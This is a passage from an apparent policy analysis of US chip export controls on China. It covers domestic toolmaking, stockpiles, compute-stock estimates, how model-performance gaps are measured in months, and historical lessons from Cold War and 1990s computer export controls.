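The last row suggests that denial itself encourages substitution. The controls mostly target tools for making chips, not for packaging them, and Chinese suppliers gained market share in chipmaking tools but lost it in packaging tools. However, Tavenner measures China's share of the world market, so faster growth in packaging elsewhere could also explain the loss.

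An average across steps is a poor measure of independence, because a factory needs every step. If China made nine of ten essential tools, the states imposing controls could still stop a new production line by withholding the tenth. Japan would also keep some leverage if a Chinese lithography machine needed Japanese chemicals.

Beijing's rules also push up the domestic share. Chipmakers adding capacity must buy more than half of their equipment at home, and the government wants 70 per cent for older processes by 2027, according to TrendForce (2026). A chipmaker could meet the first requirement with furnaces and cleaning tools while still importing all the machines that are hardest to make.

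Chinese toolmakers can gain market share at home while the country spends more on foreign tools. TrendForce cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that spending on chip equipment in China will grow from $44 billion in 2026 to $61 billion in 2028. If the domestic share rises steadily towards Yole's 39 per cent, purchases of foreign tools would still grow from about $33 billion to $41 billion.

The last steps in replacing foreign equipment take a long time, as at YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory. American suppliers provided about half of its equipment before the US restrictions of 2022. Four years later, it is aiming for 70 per cent domestic tools, but its advanced products still depend on foreign ones, according to *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026).

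The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would ban servicing of the foreign machines already installed in China, according to James. It would also bar Chinese factories from buying the NXT:1980Di, an older ASML immersion machine that some of them can still buy and that can make 7-nanometre chips.

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. If a tenth of them failed each year without foreign service, China would lose 18 a year, close to the number Aishengna plans to build in 2027. The new machines wouldn't fully replace the imported ones, but they would make a servicing ban less damaging, so Washington would gain more from a ban in 2027 than a few years later.

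### Correcting for stockpiles

When buyers expect a control, they stock up before it takes effect. Their factories then keep running on foreign inputs, so their output looks independent of foreign suppliers until the stock runs out.

In the invented example below, a factory needs 100 units of a foreign part each year and has stockpiled 200. Domestic suppliers make 20 units in the first year and then increase their output by either 10 or 20 units a year.

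| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic supply, slow growth | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Factory output, slow growth | 100 | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Domestic supply, fast growth | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Factory output, fast growth | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The factory's output is the same in both cases for two years. An analyst can see the difference in domestic supply in the second year, but not in output until the third or fourth. In the fast case, the stock lasts just long enough for domestic suppliers to nearly catch up, so a stockpile can also help a country become independent.

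The simplest correction is to subtract the output that depended on the stock. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, an increase of almost 90 per cent. Leaving out chips with foreign memory reduces the 2025 figure almost to zero and the 2026 figure to about 990,000, assuming Epoch is right that the memory in the 950PR is Chinese. Independent production is therefore lower than total production but growing much faster. Epoch expects the old stock to run out during 2026, so 2027 would be the first year in which Huawei's output mostly reflects what China can make or smuggle that year.

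Ignoring a stockpile can also make a forecast too low. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported a target of 400,000 Ascend chips for 2025, half of what Epoch now thinks Huawei made. The TSMC dies that Huawei had obtained through shell companies, which the paper also mentioned, help to explain the difference.

Stockpiled machines need a different correction because they last for decades. China accounted for 14 per cent of ASML's system sales in 2022 and 49 per cent in the first half of 2024, as Dutch export licensing took effect. ASML attributed the rise partly to filling old orders. By the second quarter of 2026 the share was back to 14 per cent. TrendForce links the recent fall to export restrictions and Beijing's push for self-sufficiency, but customers that had bought several years' worth of machines early would also buy fewer for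 a while.

Factories can take years to install and tune the machines they buy, so when SMIC adds advanced capacity in 2027, an analyst should ask when it acquired the lithography machines. If it bought them from ASML before the controls tightened, the new capacity weakens American leverage but isn't evidence that China can build more factories on its own. Purchases should be averaged over at least four years, so that analysts don't mistake a rush of buying for growth or the lull after it for independence from foreign suppliers.

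### Milestones to watch

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *China's lithography leap* sets useful thresholds for judging a machine fit for volume production, at 140 wafers an hour for immersion and 90 for EUV. Most of the lead times below come from ASML's record, but those for engineers come from SMIC's under Liang, and the one for freeing up imported machines is a rough guess.

| Milestone | What it would point to | Lead time |
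|---|---|---|
| A chief engineer moves to a Chinese chipmaker with a team | A new generation of chips | 2–5 years |
| SMIC or CXMT reorders Aishengna machines after testing the first batch | More 7-nanometre chips, as imported machines become free | 1–2 years |
| The same reorder | 7-nanometre chips in volume on Chinese machines | 6–9 years |
| A Chinese immersion machine prints 7-nanometre layers at 140 wafers an hour | 7-nanometre chips in volume on Chinese machines | About 3 years |
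| The EUV prototype makes a working chip | 5-nanometre chips in volume on Chinese EUV machines | 10–12 years |
| A Chinese EUV machine reaches 90 wafers an hour in a factory | 5-nanometre chips in volume on Chinese EUV machines | About 3 years |

A chipmaker's repeat order for a machine is better evidence that the machine works than its first order, because officials can tell a chipmaker to test a machine, but by the time it reorders, the chipmaker has seen the results. Officials can require the repeat order too, so it would help to know whether the chipmaker is using the machines to make products that customers buy.

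Analysts can also use each milestone to correct the expected lead time to the next. ASML took six years to get from its mature immersion design to a machine that could make 7-nanometre chips. If Aishengna's machines match the mature immersion design in 2026, they would be able to make 7-nanometre chips in 2032 at ASML's pace. If they could do so by 2029, China would be moving twice as fast as ASML did, and an analyst should cut the remaining three years to about a year and a half.

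## Measuring the gaps in computing power and model performance

New machines and engineers reduce American leverage only when they increase the computing power that Chinese firms can use. Most estimates put the United States six to nine times ahead of China in computing power, but only three to nine months ahead in AI models. Analysts who look only at computing power will probably conclude that the controls are working, while those who look only at models may conclude that the controls hardly matter.

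### The stock of computing power

The fullest count of China's stock comes from ChinaTalk, which adds up the chips from every channel.

| Source of computing power | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Chinese-made | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
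| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide, so Chinese firms had about a seventh. If American firms could use all the rest, the United States would have about six times as much computing power as China, but firms in other countries use some of it. In a companion article, Nick Corvino estimated China's total from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two authors worked separately until each had a number, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is within an order of magnitude of the truth.

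A reader of the article cited a Chinese government speech that gives total computing power at the end of 2025 as 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). An H100 performs about one petaflop on 16-bit numbers, so if the speech uses that measure, the total equals about 1.6 million H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk finds 1.8 million inside China.

Epoch AI uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips end up. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is about 7 times China's, but these figures describe where the chips are, not who uses them. China's share excludes servers that Chinese companies rent abroad, such as those ByteDance rents in Malaysia, and the American share includes any that Chinese companies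 rent in the United States.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some of their data centres are abroad, so the similarity to the 72 per cent is a coincidence.

The gap looks much smaller when measured by electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States at the end of 2026 and more than 24 in China, a gap of 2.3 times. But these figures include ordinary data centres that store bank records and run websites, and they don't account for how much computing a chip does per watt.

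Yearly additions of computing power matter more than the existing stock because most of the stock is recent. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the past twelve months account for about 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold. If China started with 14 per cent of the world's stock and got 5 per cent of the next year's additions, its share would fall to about 9 per cent in a year.

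American companies can now add as much AI computing power in a few months as China has in total. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of those chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. That is more than the total ChinaTalk found inside China, and more than double what Huawei is expected to make in all of 2026.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

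Training a large model requires a lot of computing power in one place, or in a few closely linked places. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's computing power from satellite images by identifying the cooling units, calculating how much heat they could remove, and inferring how much electricity the servers could use. This gave a total of 286 megawatts for four buildings. The estimate excludes a group of almost identical buildings that have too few cooling towers for AI servers. Coloured smears on the fans in some images showed that the fans were turning, and by August three of the four buildings were running.

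Satellite images can't show which chips are inside the data centre, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei's chips go into service about four months after their sale. On that basis, they estimated that it holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these have the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power, or between 8 and 31 times as much across the interval.

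Epoch AI's directory entry *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the three running buildings at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. An Nvidia B200 needs less than 0.9 kilowatts per H100e, including cooling. This inefficiency matters less to China than it would to an American operator because China has plenty of electricity, but it means that comparing megawatts overstates China's relative computing power.

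Epoch expects Horinger to reach 104,000 H100e this month and 141,000 in early 2028, when Huawei should have filled another building with its newer Ascend 950DTs. The 2028 figure is an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today. Even if no American site grew, a Chinese company would need to link about four sites of that size to run a cluster half as powerful as the largest American one at the end of 2028.

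Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. But the comparison mainly reflects what Huawei can build with its own chips. ByteDance may be able to use a larger cluster at Oracle's site in Malaysia.

| What the analyst compares | Gap |
|---|---|
| Electrical capacity of all data centres (Everlyn and colleagues) | 2.3 times |
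| Chips available to Chinese firms and the rest of the world's chips (ChinaTalk) | 6 times |
| AI chips located in each country (Epoch AI) | 7 times |
| Huawei's Horinger campus and Colossus 2 (Cottier and Bye) | 14 times |
| Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026 (Somala and Bye) | 25 times |

Other published ratios fall within this range. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at 9 to 1, and Dan Wang gives roughly 7 to 1 in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. An analyst tracking the gap over time should use one definition throughout, because switching from one row of the table to another would look like a large change in the gap.

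### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium Group's projection that the 2027 gap will rise from 6 times to 12 assumes strict enforcement. In its other, transactional path, President Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. Rhodium thinks either path makes sense only if the unregulated channels are closed.

| Path | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
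|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

A deal that lets Chinese companies rent chips openly could leave the United States with a slightly larger lead in 2027 (7 times instead of 6) than rules it doesn't enforce. By 2030, Chinese factories matter as much as American policy, since the gap is 5 times under a deal if Chinese production grows slowly and also under strict enforcement if it grows fast.

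The computing power available to Chinese firms would have to halve for the gap to double from 6 to 12 without any extra American chips. Rented chips are 36 per cent of ChinaTalk's total, and cutting off all of them would raise a gap of 6 only to about 9. Smuggled chips already in China would stay there, so the rest of the doubling would have to come mostly from Chinese firms not getting chips they would otherwise have gained during 2027.

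China's rentals of foreign computing power were growing fast. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Avdeev 2026), an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews, cites a *South China Morning Post* report that foreign cloud services would give China the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2027, up from 1 million in 2026. If Chinese firms had as much computing power from all other sources by then, ending rentals alone would halve their total.

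Strict enforcement is a demanding assumption, and Rhodium thinks a muddled middle path is more likely because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep changing. Under the transactional path, chips that Chinese firms rent inside the United States could also be counted in both the American and Chinese totals.

### How a difference in scores becomes a gap in months

Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and a model's score on them has no natural unit. A ten-point difference could be a small improvement or a very large one. Analysts therefore measure the gap by how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score.

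*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337. The first American model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

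The gap grows by a day every day until a Chinese laboratory releases a better model, and then it drops. Comparing a release-day figure from one year with a figure from between releases in another can therefore produce a false trend. A lead can also be measured in months only in retrospect. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model on 3 December, scored 368, and its lead in months will be unknown until a Chinese model reaches the same score.

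A constant gap in months can hide a growing gap in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses measurements by METR, an evaluation group, of the longest tasks that models complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. Closed models, which only their developers can run, double this length every 5.5 months. Open models, whose files anyone can download, are about 4.4 months behind. The ratio of task lengths is

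2^(gap ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

so closed models can handle tasks about 74 per cent longer. If closed models doubled their task length every 2.75 months instead, the same 4.4 months would mean tasks three times as long.

### Current readings

| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open and best closed model, general index | 3 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models, length of tasks | 4.4 |
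| Dborin, June 2026 | Open and closed models, average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| 巨潮WAVE, June 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | About 8 |
| Hoover Institution, November 2026 | Leading laboratories in each country | 6–9 |

The cybersecurity estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI. The top open model in that comparison is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The figure for DeepSeek is weaker evidence because *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题* (巨潮WAVE, 2026) doesn't name the study it comes from. In April 2026 testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Chan said only that China's top models trail by "several months or more".

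In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's V3.1 trailed the best American models on almost every benchmark, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity. That evaluation is too old to show the current gap, and the department also writes the chip controls.

Four of the six rows compare open models with closed ones, which isn't the same as comparing China with the United States. The two comparisons are nearly the same now because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones American. But Raschka finds that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, is 177 days behind. If an American company released a much stronger open model, the gap between open and closed would shrink without any progress in China. The comparison can also make China look too weak, since ByteDance and Alibaba don't openly release all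 their best models.

A short run of readings can also mislead. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a similar trend on another Artificial Analysis index and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He didn't believe the projection, because his average over 18 benchmarks had been flat for the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

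### Why the model gap stays small

An older CNAS study estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. By a rough calculation, if computing power were all that mattered, a laboratory with a seventh of its rival's computing power could match the rival's model after about 17 months, when the cost had fallen sevenfold (log 7 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.4 years). The wait should be even longer for Chinese laboratories, because CNAS's rate includes improvements in hardware, some of which the controls deny to China. Yet the estimated gaps are three to nine months.

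National gaps in computing power are an imperfect guide to gaps in model performance, partly because companies train the models and each uses only a small part of its country's chips. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. A company also divides its chips between training, experiments and serving customers. If an American laboratory with seven times as many chips as a Chinese one spends 10 per cent of them on its main training run, and the Chinese one spends 40 per cent, the American run uses only 1.75 times as much computing power. By the same formula, that would be a lead of about five months.

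Chinese laboratories have also found ways to train models with less computing power. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes new methods in DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, that significantly cut the cost of training and running the model. DeepSeek published these methods, so American laboratories can use them too, on many more chips. Published methods help the follower most when it would otherwise have needed to use computing power on failed experiments to find them.

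In distillation, a laboratory sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The laboratory gets good examples without paying for the training that made them possible, which is why, according to 巨潮WAVE, laboratories short of computing power rely on distillation to cut costs. A laboratory that depends on it can follow the leader closely but will struggle to overtake, because it needs a stronger model to copy. Its distance from the leader then depends on how quickly it can get answers from each new American model, and the supply of chips matters less.

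Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, argues that Chinese companies stayed close to their American rivals with the help of smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, and that Washington and the American laboratories moved to block all three in November. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the gap could be up to nine months. Tao (2026), in the state-run *Global Times* article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027 and quotes a Chinese telecoms expert who agrees that it could last "for quite some time".

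If the gap does reach nine months, nobody will be able to say how much of the change the chip rules caused. Timing may help a little, because the remote-access rule doesn't bind existing data centres until 17 February 2027, while American laboratories can block suspicious accounts at any time. If the gap widens for models that Chinese laboratories train before then, that would point more to curbs on distillation, provided that the laboratories hadn't already lost their rented chips.

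Benchmarks can make the gap look smaller than it is. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, a better one can hardly score higher, and a follower seems to have caught up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular period and that it is a mistake to compare models from all periods on one set. It also notes that almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for commercially valuable work, despite its scores, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that American companies sell.

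Published comparisons also leave out unreleased models, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, while a Chinese company releases its model as soon as it can, the true gap is three months larger than the published one.

The model gap is a poor indicator of American leverage over chips because distillation or a well-timed release can move it without any change in chip supply. Rhodium Group judged in August that the G7 and its partners dominated semiconductors and cloud computing but that China was at parity with them in AI models. One would expect a small gap in models if the controls mostly limited other things. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls can hold back a whole AI industry more easily than a single training run.

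The link between computing power and model performance could become tighter if AI systems take over more of the work of AI research. Parrack argues that a laboratory with more chips could then run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so a lead in computing power would increasingly mean faster progress. Rhodium describes disagreement over whether this would give the leader a decisive advantage or spread its effects over years. If the advantage were decisive, the model gap would start to follow the computing gap, and small changes in chip supply would matter far more than they do now.

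### Measures closer to the controls

The largest training run a Chinese laboratory has completed is a better indicator, especially if analysts record whose chips it used. They can measure a run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the number of days. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If each accelerator was as fast as an Ascend 910C and the run took 60 days, it used at most 2.3 million H100-equivalent days. Colossus 2 could do that much computing in about two days.

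A model's parameter count is a poor measure of the size of its training run, because a laboratory can train a large model briefly. Repeated large runs on Chinese chips would indicate that the regime's leverage is eroding irreversibly, while large runs on rented chips would indicate leakage in the controls.

Serving capacity is the number of requests a company's chips can answer at an acceptable speed. Denial should affect it more directly, because each additional user needs more computing power and no training method removes that need entirely. Totals in H100e measure serving capacity badly because they leave out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks and need many model calls, grew 4.6 times in a year, while ordinary computing power grew 2.6 times. If the newest American chips account for most of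 that difference, China is falling behind faster in serving than the H100e totals suggest.

The popularity of Chinese models doesn't measure China's serving capacity, because anyone can download an open model and run it. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes American infrastructure as a platform on which Chinese models spread. Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues, about twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. To measure China's capacity, an analyst should count only the requests that Chinese companies answer on chips they own or rent.

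Revenue figures are easier to find. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Low prices and weaker demand for paid software in China also hold this figure down, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a chip shortage.

Companies that run short of chips have to ration them. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei gave up foreign sales to serve buyers at home. AI laboratories ration access by raising prices, limiting requests, closing registration or delaying a launch. Outsiders can check most of these measures every day, and a laboratory has little reason to fake them because they drive customers away.

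American laboratories also ration access, so the useful comparison is between the limits on similar services in the two countries. If Chinese laboratories tighten their limits after 17 February while American ones keep theirs unchanged, the most likely explanation is that the remote-access rule has taken chips away from Chinese firms faster than Huawei can replace them.

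## What happened with computers, from the Soviet Union to 2016

We know how earlier controls on computers turned out, so they can show which indicators give false alarms. From 1949 the United States and its allies tried to keep fast computers from the Soviet Union, and later from China, Russia, India and others. More than once, observers had good evidence that the controls were failing, but only some of them were right.

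### Soviet copies and the Soviet lag

CoCom, the Paris committee that ran the Cold War embargo, kept a common list of goods that its members would not sell to the Eastern bloc, and a member could block another's sale. Until the mid-1980s, the United States also required its own approval for nearly every computer going to a communist country, according to *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study of computer export controls by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart.

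The Soviet Union got around the embargo mainly by copying. In 1967 its government decided to build computers compatible with IBM's System/360 instead of developing its own designs, which gave Soviet users a large library of software written for IBM's customers. But copying caused delays, because Soviet engineers had to get an American machine and its manuals, then work out the circuits, find Soviet parts to replace the American ones and set up production. The first copies reached customers in 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation.

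| American product | On sale | Closest Soviet equivalent | In use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM System/360 | 1965 | ES series, a copy | 1972 | 7 years |
| Cray-1, 160 million operations a second | 1976 | Elbrus-2, 94 million | Mid-1980s | About 10 years, and still slower |
| Intel 386 microprocessor | 1985 | None by 1991 | – | At least 6 years |

The Elbrus-2 was the fastest computer the Soviet Union put into series production. The last row comes from a joint study by the American and Russian academies of sciences, which Johnston (1998) cites in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*. The table covers three different products, so it can't show whether the lag was growing, but the difference in speed certainly was growing because American machines kept improving quickly. The Cray-2 of 1985 was about 20 times as fast as the Elbrus-2.

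At the time, smuggling looked more important. Soviet intelligence bought Western chipmaking equipment through front companies and stole thousands of documents. In 1985 the CIA estimated publicly that such acquisitions had helped cut the West's lead in microelectronics from 10–15 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. At that rate the lead would have disappeared by the early 1990s, but the academies found in 1991 that Russian factories still couldn't match a six-year-old American chip. The CIA may have correctly judged what the smugglers brought in but overestimated what Soviet factories could do with it. It also published the estimate while the Reagan administration was pressing its allies to tighten the embargo, which gave Washington a reason to stress the damage.

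One diversion did cause a crisis. Between 1982 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-guided milling machines for ship propellers, with control systems from Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker. CoCom received a tip in late 1985, and the affair became public in 1987. American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. The case is weak evidence about the overall Soviet lag, because a few machines can make a large difference to propellers without doing much for computing.

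### Controls or the Soviet economy?

Goodman and colleagues thought the computer embargo had been "effective beyond reasonable expectations" and found few examples of the Soviet bloc covertly acquiring and using Western supercomputers. Johnston explains that early supercomputers were large, manufacturers built very few of them, and they needed the maker's engineers for years afterwards, so a stolen one would have been difficult to hide and harder to keep running.

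The embargo explains why the Soviet Union had no Crays, but not why it couldn't build a good computer of its own. Even during the embargo, the Ford administration let Control Data, an American manufacturer, sell several large computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries in the 1970s, and approved others for air traffic control and a truck plant. Soviet computing still didn't catch up. A planned economy gave factories little reason to make reliable chips, since they had to meet output targets and their customers had no other supplier.

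India offers a rough comparison. Soviet scientists had been building computers that divide work among many processors since the early 1960s. India had less experience with such machines and no strong chip industry, but its engineers could buy Western processors on the open market. In 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, which combined 64 of these processors and could in theory perform 1.5 billion operations a second, about 16 times as many as the Elbrus-2. Access to ordinary commercial chips, which the embargo had limited for Soviet engineers, clearly helped a great deal.

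Russia then got the same access and did not repeat India's success. Its institutes began building machines from Western processors in the early 1990s, but most were small. Their traditional customers in the military, geophysics and aerospace had no money. Production of the most powerful all-Soviet design, which passed its state tests around 1990, ended after four units because nobody would pay for more. Buyers who did have money preferred imported workstations and personal computers. The embargo had therefore kept Soviet users from getting something they wanted, but lifting it didn't rescue the industry. The controls probably explain much of the gap in the most powerful computers, and the economy most of the gap in everything that had to be made in large numbers.

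The useful measurement for a forecaster in 1985 would have been the delay between an American product and regular production of its Soviet equivalent. That delay was public and didn't shrink. Seizures, stolen documents and a growing number of copied models all wrongly suggested that the controls were losing their leverage.

### The speed limits of the 1990s

Control became harder when computers became a consumer good. In January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped controlling exports of basic personal computers such as the IBM PC-XT, because manufacturers around the world were making them by the million. For faster machines, the United States and Japan had agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales, at first by keeping an unpublished list of the ten or so most powerful computers. From the early 1990s they used a speed limit, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).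 A machine rated at 7,000 MTOPS could in theory do seven billion operations a second.

In 1991, CoCom's members based their limit on computer exports on what buyers could get from countries outside the committee. They estimated the best available machine at 26 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). American law has a similar test, called foreign availability, for whether a target can get an item of comparable quality in sufficient quantity from sources outside the controls.

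| In force from | Limit in MTOPS | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military buyers) | Sales to China, Russia, India and similar countries |
| February 2000 | 12,300 (6,500 for military buyers) | The same countries |
| August 2000 | 20,000 | The same countries |
| Announced August 2000 | 28,000 | The same countries |
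| Announced January 2001 | 85,000 | The same countries |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | The same countries |

Most of these figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. The limit for China and Russia rose 27-fold in about six years, doubling roughly every 15 months. This rise doesn't measure how much leverage the controls lost, because a government can raise a limit for many reasons. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the launch of Intel's Itanium chip. A popular server with 32 Itaniums was rated at 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit.

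### The lower bound of controllability

The Commerce and Defense departments commissioned the 1995 Stanford study to determine where to set the speed limit. Goodman and colleagues began with three conditions for a speed limit to make sense: some important military work must require a fast computer, some hostile country must be able to do that work, and the computers must have features that let governments control them.

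The study used the third condition to derive a lower bound for the limit. The bound is the speed of the fastest computer that the target can make itself or that governments can no longer keep from a determined buyer. A limit below that speed would burden exporters without denying anyone anything. The study also listed the features that make a machine uncontrollable.

| Feature | Why it matters |
|---|---|
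| Size | A small machine needs no special room or cooling and is easy to move |
| Age | One maker said customers removed half its systems within four years, and many then went on the second-hand market |
| Ease of upgrading | Buyers can add processors without the maker's help |
| Number sold | Makers thought they would lose track somewhere between 200 machines and several thousand |
| Sales channel | When dealers resell machines, no single company sees every delivery |
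| Entry price | Below about $500,000, a university department can buy one on its own authority |

The biggest problem with a limit based on speed was that buyers could upgrade their computers. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor version of its PowerChallenge for $128,000 and an 18-processor version for $1.2 million. A buyer could legally import the small version and add processors later, and the manufacturer might not know how fast the machine was even if it knew where it was.

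Goodman and colleagues judged that a computer model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, once makers had sold enough of them and a second-hand market had formed. The computers going on sale in 1995 would therefore determine the lower bound in 1997, so it could be forecast two years ahead largely from the models already on sale. They put the bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade.

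The researchers derived an upper bound from the first condition by asking engineers in military programmes for the slowest computer that would still do their job, which few of them had considered. One group of research tasks needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, including detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000. The researchers forecast that the lower bound would pass the first group by 1997 and the second before 2000, after which a limit would protect only tasks that needed more speed. Much famous work needed far less, including the design of the F-22, the most advanced American fighter of the time, which engineers did on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS.

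### Two tests with opposite answers

The study concluded that control below 7,000 MTOPS was too expensive to be effective, according to a later summary by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). President Clinton announced looser controls in October 1995, with a new limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in China and Russia. The government approved 395 export licences for fast computers in 1995 and 42 in 1997. China bought 77 machines without a licence between January 1996 and September 1997.

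GAO criticized the study at a September 1998 hearing, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). Its main objections were that the study lacked evidence that these computers were uncontrollable, either because they were available worldwide or because governments lacked the means to track them, and that it had not assessed what countries such as China could do with them, although its sponsors had asked for this.

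Goodman, the principal author, answered the second complaint by telling GAO that the government didn't have enough data for such an assessment, and the study had recommended collecting it. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told the senators that the researchers also held confidential company sales data that they weren't allowed to publish. That may be true, but it meant outsiders couldn't check the most important estimate.

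GAO also applied the foreign-availability test and found that American companies dominated the world market, with only three Japanese firms, one German and one British competing with them. The fast computers that China, Russia and India made themselves were not good. GAO therefore concluded that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to those countries from foreign sources. Reinsch agreed that this was correct under the legal definition, but thought the right question was whether anyone could assemble a dozen fast machines from parts on open sale, since "the secret here is the chips".

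Foreign availability, the legal test, detects erosion through substitution, and there was little substitution. The lower bound mostly detects leakage, because the machines that governments couldn't track were American. A regime can lose its hold entirely through leakage while its own companies keep nearly the whole market, and the legal test would not detect the loss.

Some evidence suggests that control was easier than the study implied. In 1997 American officials discovered a Sun computer at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. One of Sun's Hong Kong distributors had allegedly sold it without a licence, the kind of sales channel the study had warned about, but the computer went back to the United States that November. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers by evading American licensing, and after two years of negotiations it agreed to move them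 to a commercial centre. Both cases involve machines that the government found, so they are not evidence about those it missed.

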